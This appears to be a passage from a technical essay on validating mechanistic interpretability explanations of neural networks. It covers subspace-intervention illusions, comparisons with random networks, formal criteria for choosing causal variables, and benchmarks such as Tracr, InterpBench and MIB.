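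Removing the part of the MLP direction that nothing later in the network can read eliminated most of the direction's effect, whereas in the residual stream most of the effect remained. The removal should have made little difference if the MLP direction had carried the signal in ordinary runs. Makelov and colleagues also replaced the MLP's weights with random numbers and found a direction with an even stronger effect, so the effect does not depend on anything the MLP learned.

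In GPT-2 XL, a larger model, Makelov and colleagues showed that a ROME edit is often close to an intervention along one direction in the MLP. When they removed the part of that direction that doesn't affect the MLP's output, the intervention raised the new answer's probability by less than a thousandth of the largest possible increase. An edit can therefore replace "Paris" with "Rome" by activating a dormant pathway in an MLP that plays no part in recalling the fact, which helps explain why ROME works in so many layers.

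### The dispute over the word "illusion"

Makelov and colleagues called these effects interpretability illusions. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), who include several developers of DAS, reject the term in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. In their own runs, the direction in the residual stream had an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of about 70% and the direction in the MLP about 4%. These results are close to the original ones, so the two sides disagree mainly about how to interpret them.

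Wu and colleagues argue that the test for illusions also rejects correct directions. In the three-neuron network, the output depends only on 2·h2 + h3, so even the direction of h3 has a part that doesn't affect the output. When they remove this part and swap along the rest, the output is 1.8 instead of 5, so the test would classify h3 as an illusion too.

This result depends on the vector's length. Removing the ignored part shortens the vector to about 0.45, and Wu and colleagues leave it at that length, whereas Makelov and colleagues define a swap with a vector of length 1. If we stretch the remaining vector to length 1, the output is 5 and h3 passes. But the misleading diagonal also gives 5, because only one direction in this network reaches the output and both vectors reduce to it. With the shortened vectors, the diagonal gives 2.6, which is closer to 5 than the 1.8 for h3. So neither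 version of the test favours the correct direction in this small network, even though the test clearly separated the MLP from the residual stream in GPT-2.

Wu and colleagues also interpret an interchange intervention accuracy of 4% as a failure to find anything. They object that preference can fall by a large percentage even when behaviour hardly changes. If the probability of the correct name drops from 50.5% to 50.25%, the preference falls by about 50%, but the model gives the same answer. Makelov and colleagues had argued that several components often contribute to one signal, and that three components, each with an effect of this size, would together change the answer.

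The criticism of the experiment on facts is stronger, because Makelov and colleagues fitted each direction to a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. A direction that returns the source's answer would pass, as would the trivial model whose only variable is the final answer. This objection doesn't apply to the name task, where they tested the directions on sentences with new names, objects and wording.

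These experiments also can't settle a conceptual disagreement. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that an unused pathway can equally be described as two signals that normally cancel out, with the swap disturbing only one of them. In the three-neuron network, both descriptions are correct, and rotating the axes turns one into the other. Makelov and colleagues think cancelling signals are unlikely in GPT-2, because almost every MLP between two communicating components would then have to contain such a pair. This is a judgement about plausibility, and Reber could fairly cite it in his favour.

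The two sides have since moved closer. Geiger, who co-wrote the reply, is also an author of the conference version, *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and colleagues, 2024). Its abstract keeps the term "interpretability illusions" but attributes the illusions to "naïve approaches to subspace interventions". The false features that Sutter, Yao and colleagues found with DAS in 2026 suggest that the problem also occurs outside the cases in the original dispute.

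### Comparisons with random networks

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and analysed the scan with then-standard methods. Parts of its brain appeared to respond because the analysis ran a very large number of tests without correcting for how many there were. With a 5% threshold, 1,000 tests on pure noise produce about 50 positive results.

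Méloux and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, argue that researchers make similar mistakes with neural networks. They gave BERT, a language model, random weights, so that it had learned nothing, and ran 300 film reviews through it. Several patterns in its activations still correlated with whether a review was positive, and a probe predicted the answer with accuracy well above chance. Correcting for the number of tests would probably remove the correlations, but the probe's accuracy is harder to dismiss.

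Méloux and colleagues therefore propose treating an explanation as a statistical estimate. Researchers first state which questions about the network the explanation should answer, which explanations they will consider and how they will measure errors. The quality of an explanation is then its average error on those questions, which for interchange interventions is 1 minus the IIA. Like Asiaee, Méloux and colleagues want a margin of error for this estimate. They also want researchers to compare it with what the same method finds in networks that lack the proposed mechanism. In a test with B random networks,

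p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as high) / (B + 1)

If 3 of 100 random networks match the trained one, p is 4/101, or about 0.04. Even 20 random networks are enough to get p below 0.05 if none of them matches the trained one.

Méloux and colleagues ran this test with 100 random networks on three kinds of probe:

- **Sentiment.** Probes on every layer of trained BERT did much better than guessing, but no layer was significantly better than the random networks. The gap did grow in the later layers.
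- **Parts of speech.** Only the middle layers of BERT beat the random networks.
- **Location.** Researchers had used probes to predict the latitude and longitude of places from a language model's activations. In Pythia-160m, the embeddings, which represent the tokens before the first layer, already explained about 45% of the variation. Random layers reduced this to about 38%. The final layers of the trained model did significantly better than the random ones, so training had added something.

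A probe can do well on sentiment and parts of speech even when the network is random, because the network still receives the words. "Terrible" usually marks a bad review, and a probe can often recognize the word after random layers have scrambled it. Méloux and colleagues warn that a layer may still contain the information even if its probe does no better than one trained on a random network. That comparison measures what the trained layers add to the input, whereas comparing the probe with guessing measures whether it can recover the information at all.

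Sutter and colleagues obtained perfect IIA on untrained language models by using complex maps, which is the same kind of warning. But comparing with random networks would not catch every error in this section. Wang and Veitch had to compare with random locations in a trained network, and Makelov and colleagues had to remove the unreadable part of a direction.

Exposing other errors takes a different intervention. Méloux and colleagues describe a network in which two components, A and B, both copy an input of 0 or 1, and the output is 1 if either component is 1. If a researcher removes either component, the network still works perfectly, so the remaining one looks like the whole mechanism. Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't help, because the A-only and B-only explanations are equally simple. But if the input is 0 and the researcher sets A to 1, the output becomes 1, which contradicts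 the B-only explanation. The same experiment on B rules out the A-only explanation, leaving only the one that includes both components.

Researchers have continued to find such problems. Méloux and colleagues cite 2025 work in which minor experimental choices changed which circuit a search identified. They also cite 2026 studies of models that reason in their activations instead of in written text. These hidden "thoughts" often did not cause the model's answer, which cast doubt on proposed explanations of how they lead to it.

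### Whether judgement or controls found the errors

Reber can read this history as support for his argument. Each intervention seemed precise until somebody asked whether it measured the right thing, and no formula required them to ask. A person also has to choose the control, and a badly chosen one can mislead, as the first comparison with random heads did. On this reading, somebody still has to judge what a result means, however many controls researchers add.

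The experiments fit a second reading better. Hase and colleagues edited other layers, Wang and Veitch edited random heads, Makelov and colleagues removed part of a direction, and Méloux and colleagues gave the network random weights. In each case, the decisive result was a difference between two scores, so nobody had to judge whether a variable's values seemed right. Either result was also possible. For example, the random heads could have done worse even with the best edit, which would have supported the original location.

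Expectations also contributed to some errors. Researchers expected an edit at the traced layer to work, and it did. They expected the heads with accurate probes to control truthfulness, and editing them made the model more truthful. A closer look at the same results would only have confirmed what they believed. Someone had to suspect a problem before choosing a control, but the suspicion didn't determine the result, and researchers can now run these controls routinely, even when they don't suspect a problem. Several require little more than running the network again.

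Reber's argument is stronger for variables that pass the controls. The direction in GPT-2's residual stream passed every test that Makelov and colleagues applied, and they describe it as the position of the repeated name. But in a sentence with only two names, "the repeated name came second" is true exactly when "the name to copy came first" is. The two definitions give the same values on every test sentence, so controls with random weights or random directions can't distinguish them. Sentences with more names might.

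For truthfulness, more sentences might not be enough. Suppose one head in Alpaca-7B had beaten every random head, even when each was given its best edit. That control would have shown that the head has a special influence on the graders' scores, but not that the scores measure truthfulness rather than, say, a cautious tone. To check that, somebody who knows what "truthful" means would have to compare the scores with the answers.

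## Choosing variables by a formal criterion

Controls can show that a direction in a network carries a signal, but not which of several definitions the signal matches. If a rule could pick the variables of a high-level model, nobody would have to recognise them, and Reber would be wrong that the formalism cannot define them. Philosophers, statisticians and machine learning researchers have proposed such rules. Each gives a definite answer once its assumptions are accepted, so confidence in the answer depends largely on how well those assumptions are supported.

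### Grue and mixed variables

In 1955 the philosopher Nelson Goodman used the invented word "grue" to argue that observations alone don't tell us which properties to generalise from. *Counterfactuals and Grue* defines something as grue if it is green and observed, or blue and unobserved. Every emerald examined so far is green, and therefore also grue. These observations fit both "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue", but the second implies that unobserved emeralds are blue.

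*Gruesome Counterfactuals* (Warren, 2021) describes one of the most popular answers, which is that an observed emerald would still have been green if nobody had observed it, but would not have been grue. This answer works well for a network. Suppose a researcher defines a variable as x + y on every input tested so far and as y + z on all others. This definition passes every test to date, but the network's weights are the same whether or not anyone has tested an input, so nothing in the network could follow such a rule.

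Variables that mix other variables are harder to dismiss. Spirtes, in *Variable Definition and Causal Inference*, imagines two particles that stay where they are, with independent positions P1 and P2. He then describes the same particles with two mixtures:

C = 2·P1 + P2, D = P1 + 2·P2

Anyone who knows C and D can work out P1 and P2, so the two descriptions contain the same information. Any intervention on one pair of variables can also be described exactly as an intervention on the other. If P2 is 3 and someone moves the first particle to 0, C becomes 3 and D becomes 6, so changing one position changes both mixtures. Similarly, changing C while keeping D the same requires moving both particles.

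The same construction works for the addition network. Suppose L3 holds S1 and L1 holds w, each as an ordinary number, and the network adds them. A researcher proposes C = 2·S1 + w and D = S1 + 2·w as the variables, with (C + D)/3 as the output. For the base input [1, 3, 5], S1 is 4 and w is 5, so C is 13, D is 14 and the output is 27/3 = 9. For the source input [5, 3, 6], C is 22. If we set C to 22 in the base run and leave D at 14, this model predicts 36/3 = 12. To make the matching change in the network, we solve the two equations to get S1 = 10 and w = 2, then write these values into L3 and L1. The network also returns 12.

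| Test | Do C and D pass? |
|---|---|
| Correct output on ordinary runs | Yes |
| Interchange interventions on C or D | Yes, for every pair of inputs, if the network also adds fractions correctly |
| Linear abstraction map | Yes |
| New inputs | Yes |
| Each variable in its own part of the network | No, because each one needs both L1 and L3 |
| Variables that vary independently of each other | No, their correlation is about 0.82 when the inputs are random digits |

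Requiring the axes to be at right angles, as distributed alignment search (DAS) does, would exclude this pair but allow an equally artificial one, 2·S1 + w and 2·w − S1.

Spirtes argues that location can help identify the right variables only when they occupy separate regions of space. The positions of particles seem like the right variables because each particle has its own region, but IQ and personality don't occupy separate regions, and neither do a country's output and its inflation. Both cases occur in neural networks. Separate neurons can hold separate variables, but when several variables share a layer as overlapping directions, researchers still have to choose the axes.

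Simplicity might help instead. In another of Spirtes's examples, A causes B, but B does not affect A. When he describes the same system using two mixtures of A and B, each mixture depends on the other, so the causal graph has a loop instead of a single arrow. *Green and grue causal variables* (Eberhardt 2016) extends Spirtes's result to linear causal models in general and examines how far interventions or a preference for simpler systems can help choose between such descriptions. Eberhardt takes the original result to suggest that there is no "correct" set of causal variables.

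The philosopher James Woodward has recommended criteria for choosing variables. Greene (2020) argues in *Nomadic concepts, variable choice, and the social sciences* that these criteria are difficult to apply in the social sciences, where people dispute what many concepts mean or use one word for several loosely related things. "Truthful" and "helpful" are concepts of this sort, so a criterion that works for S1 may not work for them.

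### Merging states that have the same effects

Interventions can give evidence against a choice of variable, as they did with total cholesterol. Spirtes recounts that doctors once thought high cholesterol caused heart attacks, then discovered that one kind (LDL) causes them and another (HDL) prevents them. Raising total cholesterol could therefore be harmful or protective, depending on which kind rises.

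Causal feature learning turns this observation into a rule. Eberhardt, in *Causal Macro Variables*, presents joint work with Krzysztof Chalupka and Pietro Perona on variables that summarise more detailed ones. The rule starts from a detailed variable A and a chosen outcome Y, and gives two states a and b the same value in the summary if

P(Y | do(A = a)) = P(Y | do(A = b))

Here "do" means that somebody sets A instead of observing it. A standard example in philosophy is a pigeon that pecks at any shade of red. If an experimenter shows it many colours and records whether it pecks, the rule merges scarlet with crimson, and green with blue. This produces a variable with two values, which the experimenter did not need the concept of red to find.

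The rule can also find S1. Suppose L3 holds the first two numbers separately, so that it has 100 possible states. We write each state into runs with every possible third number and record the outputs. For any given third number, the states for (1, 3), (2, 2) and (4, 0) lead to the same output, so the rule merges them. The result is 19 groups, one for each sum from 0 to 18, even though nobody specified addition in advance.

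But L3 does not hold a sum in this case. The rule has found what the rest of the network responds to, which is different from what the network stores at that point. If we apply the rule to the second and third inputs instead, it merges them by their sum as well, so we can't use it to determine which addition comes first.

The groups also depend on the choice of outcome, Y. If Y is only whether the total is odd or even, the 19 groups become two. If Y is a chatbot's exact next-token probabilities, hardly any states merge, because almost every change in the activations alters those probabilities slightly. Many states merge if Y is only whether the chatbot answers outright or adds a warning. But if the chosen activations alone determine the response, the summary is just the response, as in the trivial model whose only variable is the final answer.

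Causal feature learning rejects C if C is the model's only variable, because the same value of C can occur with different totals. C is 13 both when S1 is 4 and w is 5 and when S1 is 6 and w is 1, but the total is 9 in the first case and 7 in the second. Adding D to the model removes this ambiguity, because D is 14 in the first case and 8 in the second. As Spirtes notes, whether an action counts as changing a single variable depends on which other variables researchers have included.

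### Three levels of causal claim

Merging states requires evidence from interventions, which researchers often lack. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that language model researchers often make stronger kinds of claims than their evidence can support. The paper uses Judea Pearl's three levels of causal claim, with a chatbot's refusal of harmful requests as the example.

| Level | Question | What a positive result supports | What it leaves open |
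|---|---|---|---|
| Association | Do some activations correlate with refusal? | Researchers can read refusal from this layer | Whether the layer computes refusal |
| Intervention | Does changing the activations change how often the model refuses? | Changing them has this effect under the tested conditions | Whether this is the only mechanism, or works on new attacks |
| Counterfactual | On one prompt where an attack succeeded, what change would have caused refusal? | That change would have worked on that prompt | Whether it would work on other prompts |

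Joshi and colleagues write that counterfactual claims are largely unverifiable without controlled supervision, which seems too strong for a network that anyone can rerun. If the claim is that a specified change at layer 12 would have caused refusal on a particular prompt, a researcher can make the change and check whether the model refuses. It is harder to verify that the change altered "the model's recognition of harm" and not something else that also leads to refusal, because this requires knowing what the activations represent.

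They also classified 186 claims from 50 papers and found that about half could be read as stronger than their evidence. They had to assign verbs such as "encodes" and "mediates" to levels, but some researchers may use these words more loosely. So the result is better evidence that the field's vocabulary is ambiguous than that half of its findings are wrong.

### Recovering hidden variables

Causal representation learning tries to recover variables that nobody has labelled. In the usual setup, hidden variables c produce the data x through an unknown function g, so x = g(c). Researchers look for assumptions under which the data determine c, at least up to an equivalence class, a set of answers that the evidence can't tell apart. The usual aim is to recover the variables in an unknown order and on unknown scales:

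h = P·D·c

D multiplies each variable by its own constant, and P changes their order. If the hidden variables behind a set of film reviews are sentiment and length, recovering 3 × length and −2 × sentiment counts as success, but recovering sentiment + length does not, because it mixes the two.

A formal criterion can't choose the variables without some assumption. A common method trains an encoder r, which turns the data into a few variables, and a decoder q, which rebuilds the data from them. Training reduces the error ‖x − q(r(x))‖². Joshi and colleagues point out that an encoder that also scrambles the variables with an invertible function has the same error if its decoder unscrambles them first. By this measure, an encoder that produces S1 and w is therefore no better than one that produces C and D.

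Sparse autoencoders, which many researchers use to find variables in language models, add a penalty for using many variables at once. The penalty narrows the choice of variables, but different sets can still score about equally well.

Joshi and three other researchers proposed a stronger remedy in 2025, the sparse shift autoencoder. It learns from pairs of texts that differ in a few unknown concepts. If the pairs vary enough, the concepts that change are identifiable up to order and scale. But if sentiment and topic always change together, adding more such pairs won't separate them.

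Suppose every pair of texts contains a negative film review and a positive hotel review. Let s be the sentiment and t the topic, both coded as 0 for the film review and 1 for the hotel review. Then s, t, (s + t)/2 and 3s − 2t all rise by 1 from the film review to the hotel review, so the data fit all four variables equally well.

The data could also include pairs in which only sentiment (s) changes and pairs in which only topic (t) changes. In each of these pairs, one variable changes if the variables are s and t, but both change if they are the mixtures (s + t)/2 and (s − t)/2. A method that minimizes the number of changed variables can then select s and t without anyone labelling a review.

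What researchers can identify in a network depends on which inputs and interventions they use. Joshi and colleagues compare this to two iron filings, only one of which is magnetised. The filings look and weigh the same, and only someone with a magnet can tell them apart.

How much researchers need to identify depends on their purpose. Joshi and colleagues write that classifying texts only requires recovering the variables up to a linear mixture, so C and D would work as well as S1 and w. Steering a model towards a concept requires identifying the right group of dimensions, because a concept may spread over several. Editing a single piece of knowledge requires identifying the individual variables.

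### The shortest total description

Another rule is to choose the variables that give the shortest complete account of the data:

total length = length of the model + length of the corrections it needs

Researchers measure length in bits, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question. In the addition example, the total can be any of the 28 whole numbers from 0 to 27, so writing down a total takes log₂ 28, or about 4.81 bits. Without an intermediate variable, the model is a list of 1,000 totals, which takes 4,807 bits.

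With S1, we need two shorter tables. One gives S1 for each of the 100 pairs of first and second numbers. S1 has 19 possible values, so this table takes 100 × log₂ 19, or 425 bits. The other gives the total for each of the 190 combinations of S1 and the third number, and takes 913 bits. Together they take 1,338 bits.

A coarser variable would make the tables shorter still. Suppose we stop counting at 15 and treat sums of 16, 17 and 18 as 15. The tables then take 1,169 bits, but the model gets 60 inputs wrong. Correcting each error takes about 14.8 bits to identify the input among the 1,000 and give its correct total.

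| Intermediate variable | Model | Corrections | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4,807 bits | 0 | 4,807 bits |
| x + y | 1,338 bits | 0 | 1,338 bits |
| x + y, but never above 15 | 1,169 bits | 886 bits | 2,055 bits |
| y + z | 1,338 bits | 0 | 1,338 bits |

This rule determines how finely to divide a variable without relying on anyone's opinion of the result. However, x + y and y + z tie, because ordinary inputs and outputs don't favour either. If we also have to describe the results of interchange interventions, each swap that one model predicts wrongly adds a correction, which breaks the tie.

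Description length is less helpful with C and D. If we write formulas instead of tables, x + y is shorter than 2(x + y) + z. But in a language whose basic terms are C and D, S1 is (2C − D)/3, which is longer than C. This is Goodman's problem again. Mathematicians have proved that switching between two general-purpose programming languages changes the length of the shortest description by at most a fixed number of bits, regardless of the amount of data. With enough data, a model that keeps making errors will therefore lose to an error-free one in any such language. But the pair S1 and w and the pair C and D both make no errors, so which pair has the shorter description depends on the language.

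Researchers could choose variables by counting connections in the network. If L3 holds S1, a later neuron needs one connection to read S1 but two to read C. This is a reason to prefer S1 that doesn't depend on which variable people find natural.

### Whether networks contain explanations to be found

A short description of something does not always explain it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, connect understanding with compression but observe that a zip file doesn't obviously help anyone understand its contents. They want the explanation that a network already contains. They argue that a network that has learned to handle new inputs has formed internal structure, and that the ideal explanation describes the network's behaviour in terms of that structure.

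An explanation can be right or wrong about how a network computes its output. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call an explanation explanatorily faithful to the extent that the states it gives for each layer closely match the network's activations at that layer. A model that starts by adding the last two numbers is therefore unfaithful to a network that starts by adding the first two, even though their outputs match.

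To compare S1 = 4 with the numbers in L3, someone still has to supply an abstraction map and decide how close the match must be. The definition also works best if there is only one ideal explanation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that there is, but the small networks that compute "exclusive or" each had many explanations that passed the usual tests. Even if only one of these is the real explanation, researchers need another standard to identify it.

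Ayonrinde and Jaburi set four conditions for a mechanistic explanation. It must concern the network itself, not the wider system of prompts and tools around it. It must refer to things that are really in the network, not just to useful simplifications. It must trace causes step by step without gaps, and evidence must be able to prove it wrong. Both orders of addition could meet these conditions as proposals, so the conditions define what kind of explanation to look for without ranking the candidates. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call the question of what makes one explanation better than another a core problem for future work, and their companion paper evaluates interpretability methods by their explanatory virtues.

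For individual variables, they adopt three requirements from earlier work by Harding. Activations represent a property if they carry information about it, if the network uses that information, and if an experimenter can make the network mistake an input for one that has the property. If the property is politeness, a probe should be able to detect it in the activations, removing it should make the network's replies worse, and patching in activations from a polite message should make the network treat a rude one as polite. A researcher has to propose politeness as a candidate before running any of these tests.

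Ayonrinde and Jaburi also accept that the best explanation depends partly on the person who wants it. Someone who needs a safety guarantee needs a more precise explanation than someone who wants a rough way to steer the model, and people more easily understand explanations that use concepts they already have. But faithfulness doesn't depend on the person, so an explanation can be too detailed for someone's purpose and still describe the model accurately.

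### The relocation reply

Reber has an answer to every rule of this kind. In *Your Causal Variables Are Irreducibly Subjective*, he writes that causal abstraction "cannot eliminate the subjectivity of variable definitions — only relocate it". Researchers restrict abstraction maps to linear ones, for example, but he regards the restriction as a modelling choice that only subjective judgement can validate. Extended from unsupervised learning to formal rules in general, his argument runs as follows:

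1. Every rule for choosing variables rests on an assumption.
2. The rule cannot justify its own assumption.
3. People trust the assumption because the rule's output looks right in familiar cases.
4. Therefore, the chosen variables still rest on people's expectations.

Researchers who don't share Reber's conclusion accept much of the early part of the argument. Joshi and colleagues write that there is "no free lunch" in interpretability, because supervision enters through the interactions a method relies on and through the interpretation of its results. Ayonrinde and Jaburi note that even the supposedly unsupervised sparse autoencoder assumes that networks represent concepts linearly and use only a few at a time.

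Step 3 is the weak point because it doesn't fit causal feature learning, where someone has to choose the outcome Y. A researcher who wants to know what makes a chatbot add warnings chooses warnings as the outcome because the question is about warnings, not because the resulting groups look right. The answer depends on the question, as it does in any science.

The argument also proves too much if it is meant to show that only expectations support the result. A thermometer relies on the assumption that its liquid expands steadily as it warms. It can't confirm this by itself, and the first people to trust one presumably did so partly because its reading rose on days that felt hot. By the same reasoning, every temperature reading would rest on what people expect to feel. But people now trust thermometers over those feelings. A deep cellar seems cool in summer and warm in winter, while a thermometer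 shows that its temperature hardly changes. People believe the thermometer because instruments built on different principles agree with it and predictions based on its readings come true.

Predictions can support an assumption about a network in the same way. Suppose a method assumes that sentiment and topic vary separately in its training texts, and it recovers one variable for each. If the assumption is correct, changing the sentiment variable should turn a positive hotel review into a negative one. If the output becomes a film review instead, something is wrong, even if the variables looked sensible on the original texts. Joshi and colleagues say a practical reason to want identifiability is that researchers then know which assumption to check and what kind of failure to expect if it is false.

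Familiar cases are also a poor guide to whether a method works. Joshi and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which automatically written descriptions of sparse autoencoder variables scored well even on networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. A researcher who trusted the method because such descriptions seemed right would have trusted it on those networks too.

Reber can reply that someone has to judge whether the new text is still a hotel review. But that judgment, like the one about politeness, requires understanding the text, not having an expectation about the experiment. His reply is strongest when an assumption doesn't affect any prediction. If researchers look only at outputs, the choice between S1 with w and C with D doesn't affect any prediction, so they have to choose by location, independence or simplicity.

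### Finding a variable and giving it a name

The rules in this section find variables but don't name them. Causal feature learning can sort 100 states into 19 groups, but a researcher still has to notice that the groups correspond to sums. A computer can check that name because a sum has a formula. In the pigeon example, though, someone who can see colours has to identify the two groups as red and everything else.

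Identifiability results leave the same gap. If a method recovers variables only up to order and scale, it doesn't determine which one is sentiment, or whether a high value means praise or complaint. Someone could settle this quickly by reading a few reviews, but those reviews might suggest the wrong name if the variable tracks politeness closely and sentiment only loosely.

Some variables may have no human name. Ayonrinde and Jaburi discuss whether networks might use "alien concepts", which people could not understand even with good explanations. They argue that mechanistic interpretability can succeed only if such concepts are rare or unimportant, but they do not prove that this is the case. Other concepts are unfamiliar, but people could learn them. Joshi and colleagues mention work in which concepts from a chess program helped grandmasters improve, and suggest that researchers may need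 new words for some of what they find.

A formal rule has an advantage when a variable matches no concept researchers already know, because they have no prior expectations about it. They can't check the variable against familiar examples, but they can still calculate its value on a new input, change that value and see whether the network behaves as the causal model predicts.

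## Testing validation methods on systems whose mechanism is known

Researchers who doubt a validation score can first test it on a system they already understand. They write down the right explanation of that system along with some wrong ones, and check whether the score distinguishes the right one from the wrong ones. If it does, they can use the score on networks that nobody understands yet, without judging each new explanation by whether it looks right. But they have to be right about the known system, and the new networks have to resemble it in the ways that affect the score.

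### Neuroscience methods on a microprocessor

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tested standard neuroscience methods on the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I and the Commodore 64. Engineers understand this chip at every level, and a simulation gives the state of all 3,510 transistors at every moment. The researchers had the simulated chip start up three video games, including Donkey Kong, and analysed the transistors as if they were neurons.

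They first removed one transistor at a time. Removing any of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and removing any of 1,560 others stopped all three games. Removing any of the remaining 385 stopped some games but not others. These 385 transistors do simple jobs such as adding, which one game needed and another didn't, so a neuroscientist who concluded from this result that the chip has Donkey Kong transistors would be wrong.

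Other methods were misleading too. Some transistors switched on at rates that depended strongly on the brightness of the last pixel drawn, although they had no direct connection with brightness. Granger causality, which checks whether one region's past activity helps to predict another's, correctly found that the chip's registers affect its accumulator, which stores the results of arithmetic. But in one game it missed the accumulator's influence on the registers.

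Jonas and Kording concluded that the results fell well short of a satisfying understanding. They could recognise the mistakes because they knew how the chip works, but they had no score for how wrong each method was, so their overall verdict relied on their own judgement. They also warned against generalising from processors to brains.

### Networks built from a program

A processor is very different from a language model. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) presents a way to build a transformer, the type of network used for language models, with a known mechanism. Tracr is a compiler that translates programs into the weights of a transformer. The programs are written in RASP, a small language whose operations correspond to what a transformer can do. An operation on each token separately becomes an MLP, and an operation that combines information from different tokens becomes an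 attention head. The compiler arranges these pieces in layers and gives each variable its own directions in the residual stream.

One program calculates what fraction of the tokens so far are "x". For the text "xacx", an MLP marks the tokens as 1, 0, 0, 1. An attention head then averages the marks up to each position, which gives 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2. The compiled network has 14 activations per token, of which 12 encode the input, one holds the mark and one holds the fraction. If a search method places the mark somewhere else, researchers can tell that it is wrong without judging whether its answer is plausible.

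Compiled networks are much tidier than trained ones, though. Most of their weights and activations are zero, and their variables don't overlap. A method could do well on them by exploiting this tidiness.

### Networks trained to contain a mechanism

In *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) therefore trained networks to contain a chosen mechanism. They started from interchange intervention training, which works like distributed alignment search (DAS) in reverse. It fixes the variable's location and adjusts the weights until swapping activations there has the predicted effect.

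The problem is that this method never intervenes on the rest of the network. Suppose the high-level model has one variable, equal to 3x + 2, and returns it as the output. The network could compute

a = 3x + 2, b = x, c = x, output = a + b − c

Only a has a counterpart in the high-level model. If the base input is 1 and the source input is 4, swapping a changes the output from 5 to 14, as predicted. Every such swap gives the predicted output, so the interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is 100%. But swapping b alone changes the output from 5 to 8, even though b plays no part in the high-level model.

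During training, Gupta and colleagues swapped parts outside the intended mechanism as well as parts inside it, and penalised the network if swapping the outside parts changed its answer. They trained the 16 networks in their main comparison until both kinds of swap worked every time. The full collection has 86 networks. The weights of these networks are distributed much more like those of ordinarily trained networks than compiled weights are.

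Even in these systems, the mechanism isn't known for certain. When Gupta and colleagues set the activations of parts outside the intended mechanism to zero instead of swapping them, the output did change. They suggest that the networks may not entirely follow the intended mechanisms, although researchers widely regard setting activations to zero as an unreliable test.

Methods that search for circuits performed differently on the collection. ACDC, which tests connections by intervening on them, did significantly better than subnetwork probing, which learns which parts to switch off. An earlier comparison on a few tasks had found no clear difference between the two. Attribution patching, which estimates the effects of interventions from gradients (how sensitive the output is to small changes), did poorly. But this may be because of how Gupta and colleagues built the networks. The gradients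 were unusually small, possibly because the networks were trained to 100% on both kinds of swap.

### Adding ordinary language models

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (*MIB*; Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) compares methods on four ordinarily trained language models. The tasks are arithmetic, two kinds of multiple-choice question, and completing a sentence with the right name. Participants all use the same pairs of base and source inputs, and their final scores come from test data they can't see. The hidden data for the name task contain new names and objects, so a map that only memorises the familiar names should fail.

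For circuits, the score measures how much of the network's behaviour a part of it reproduces:

faithfulness = (m(circuit) − m(nothing)) / (m(network) − m(nothing))

Here m measures how strongly the model prefers one answer to another, and "nothing" means that all components have been replaced with activations from the source input. If m is 4 for the whole network, 0 for nothing and 3 for the circuit, faithfulness is 75%. Mueller and colleagues calculate faithfulness at ten circuit sizes, from 0.1% of the connections to all of them, so that a method can't score well just because one size suits it.

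This makes methods comparable but doesn't reveal the true mechanism of a trained model, because a circuit with high faithfulness may be only one of many that work. Mueller and colleagues therefore added a fifth network, trained in the same way as those in InterpBench to solve the name task with a known circuit. They can count how many of that circuit's connections a method finds.

### Right and wrong explanations of ten systems

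These benchmarks mostly test methods for finding explanations. Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues (2026), in *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems*, tested the scores themselves. They collected ten systems with accepted explanations:

- a gas of simulated particles, explained by the ideal gas law or a more refined version of it
- simulated predators and prey, explained by equations for the size of each population
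- two simulations of spreading heat, explained by the heat equation
- a magnet, explained by a standard grid model
- a network of fruit fly genes, explained by a rule that one gene's activity switches on another in neighbouring cells
- a logic circuit and a transistor circuit, both explained by the arithmetic they perform
- the MOS 6502, described as transistors, logic gates or instructions
- a transformer compiled with Tracr that ranks three numbers by size

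For each system, the researchers wrote the high-level model and the abstraction map by hand, then made broken versions. Some had a wrong rule, such as ranking the numbers in reverse. Others changed the system, for example by fixing one bit of the processor's accumulator at 0. The gene network also had a broken map, which linked the rule to cells that weren't neighbours.

Méloux and colleagues then tried more than thirty scores. Some, such as those that compare how two models change over time, apply to only a few systems. Several others, including scores from information theory, gave high errors even to correct explanations. One of these, the Sobol index, measures how much each input contributes to the variation in the output. They caution that they often calculated it from too few samples, so its poor result doesn't show that it is useless. Scores based on interventions and an abstraction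 map distinguished correct explanations from incorrect ones most reliably.

### The causal abstraction error

Méloux and colleagues propose a new score of this kind, the causal abstraction error (CAE). It takes the two sides of the consistency condition, measures how far apart they are, and averages the result:

CAE = E[ D( τ(L(x; i)), H(τ(x); ω(i)) ) ]

D measures the difference between two results, for example as 0 when they agree and 1 when they don't. E is the average over randomly chosen inputs and interventions. A perfect explanation has a CAE of 0.

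A computer can choose interventions from the top down. It picks one or more high-level variables, gives each a random value from its whole range, and sets the low-level system to a random state that the map translates into those values. It can also work from the bottom up, setting low-level values first and translating them into high-level ones.

CAE also tests the parts that the explanation calls irrelevant. In some of the trials, the computer overwrites these parts with random values and leaves the high-level model alone. If the output changes, the change counts as an error. For instance, suppose an explanation claims that the output is simply a copy of m, but the system really computes

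output = m or (a xor b)

In ordinary runs, a and b are equal, so "a xor b" (exclusive or) is false. The output therefore always matches m, and the explanation seems perfect. If the computer sets a to 1 and b to 0 while m is 0, the output becomes 1 and the explanation fails.

This is one of six small experiments designed by Méloux and colleagues. In each, the broken explanation either gives the right output on ordinary runs or fails only under particular interventions. They calculated every score 100 times for the right explanation and 100 times for the broken one, and counted the error as detected if the two sets of scores differed significantly.

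| What is wrong with the explanation | IIA | CAE without the irrelevance test | Full CAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| It omits a resource that affects the number of prey | missed | missed | detected |
| It omits a backup route through a and b | missed | missed | detected |
| It gives an intermediate variable the wrong value and corrects for this later | missed | detected | detected |
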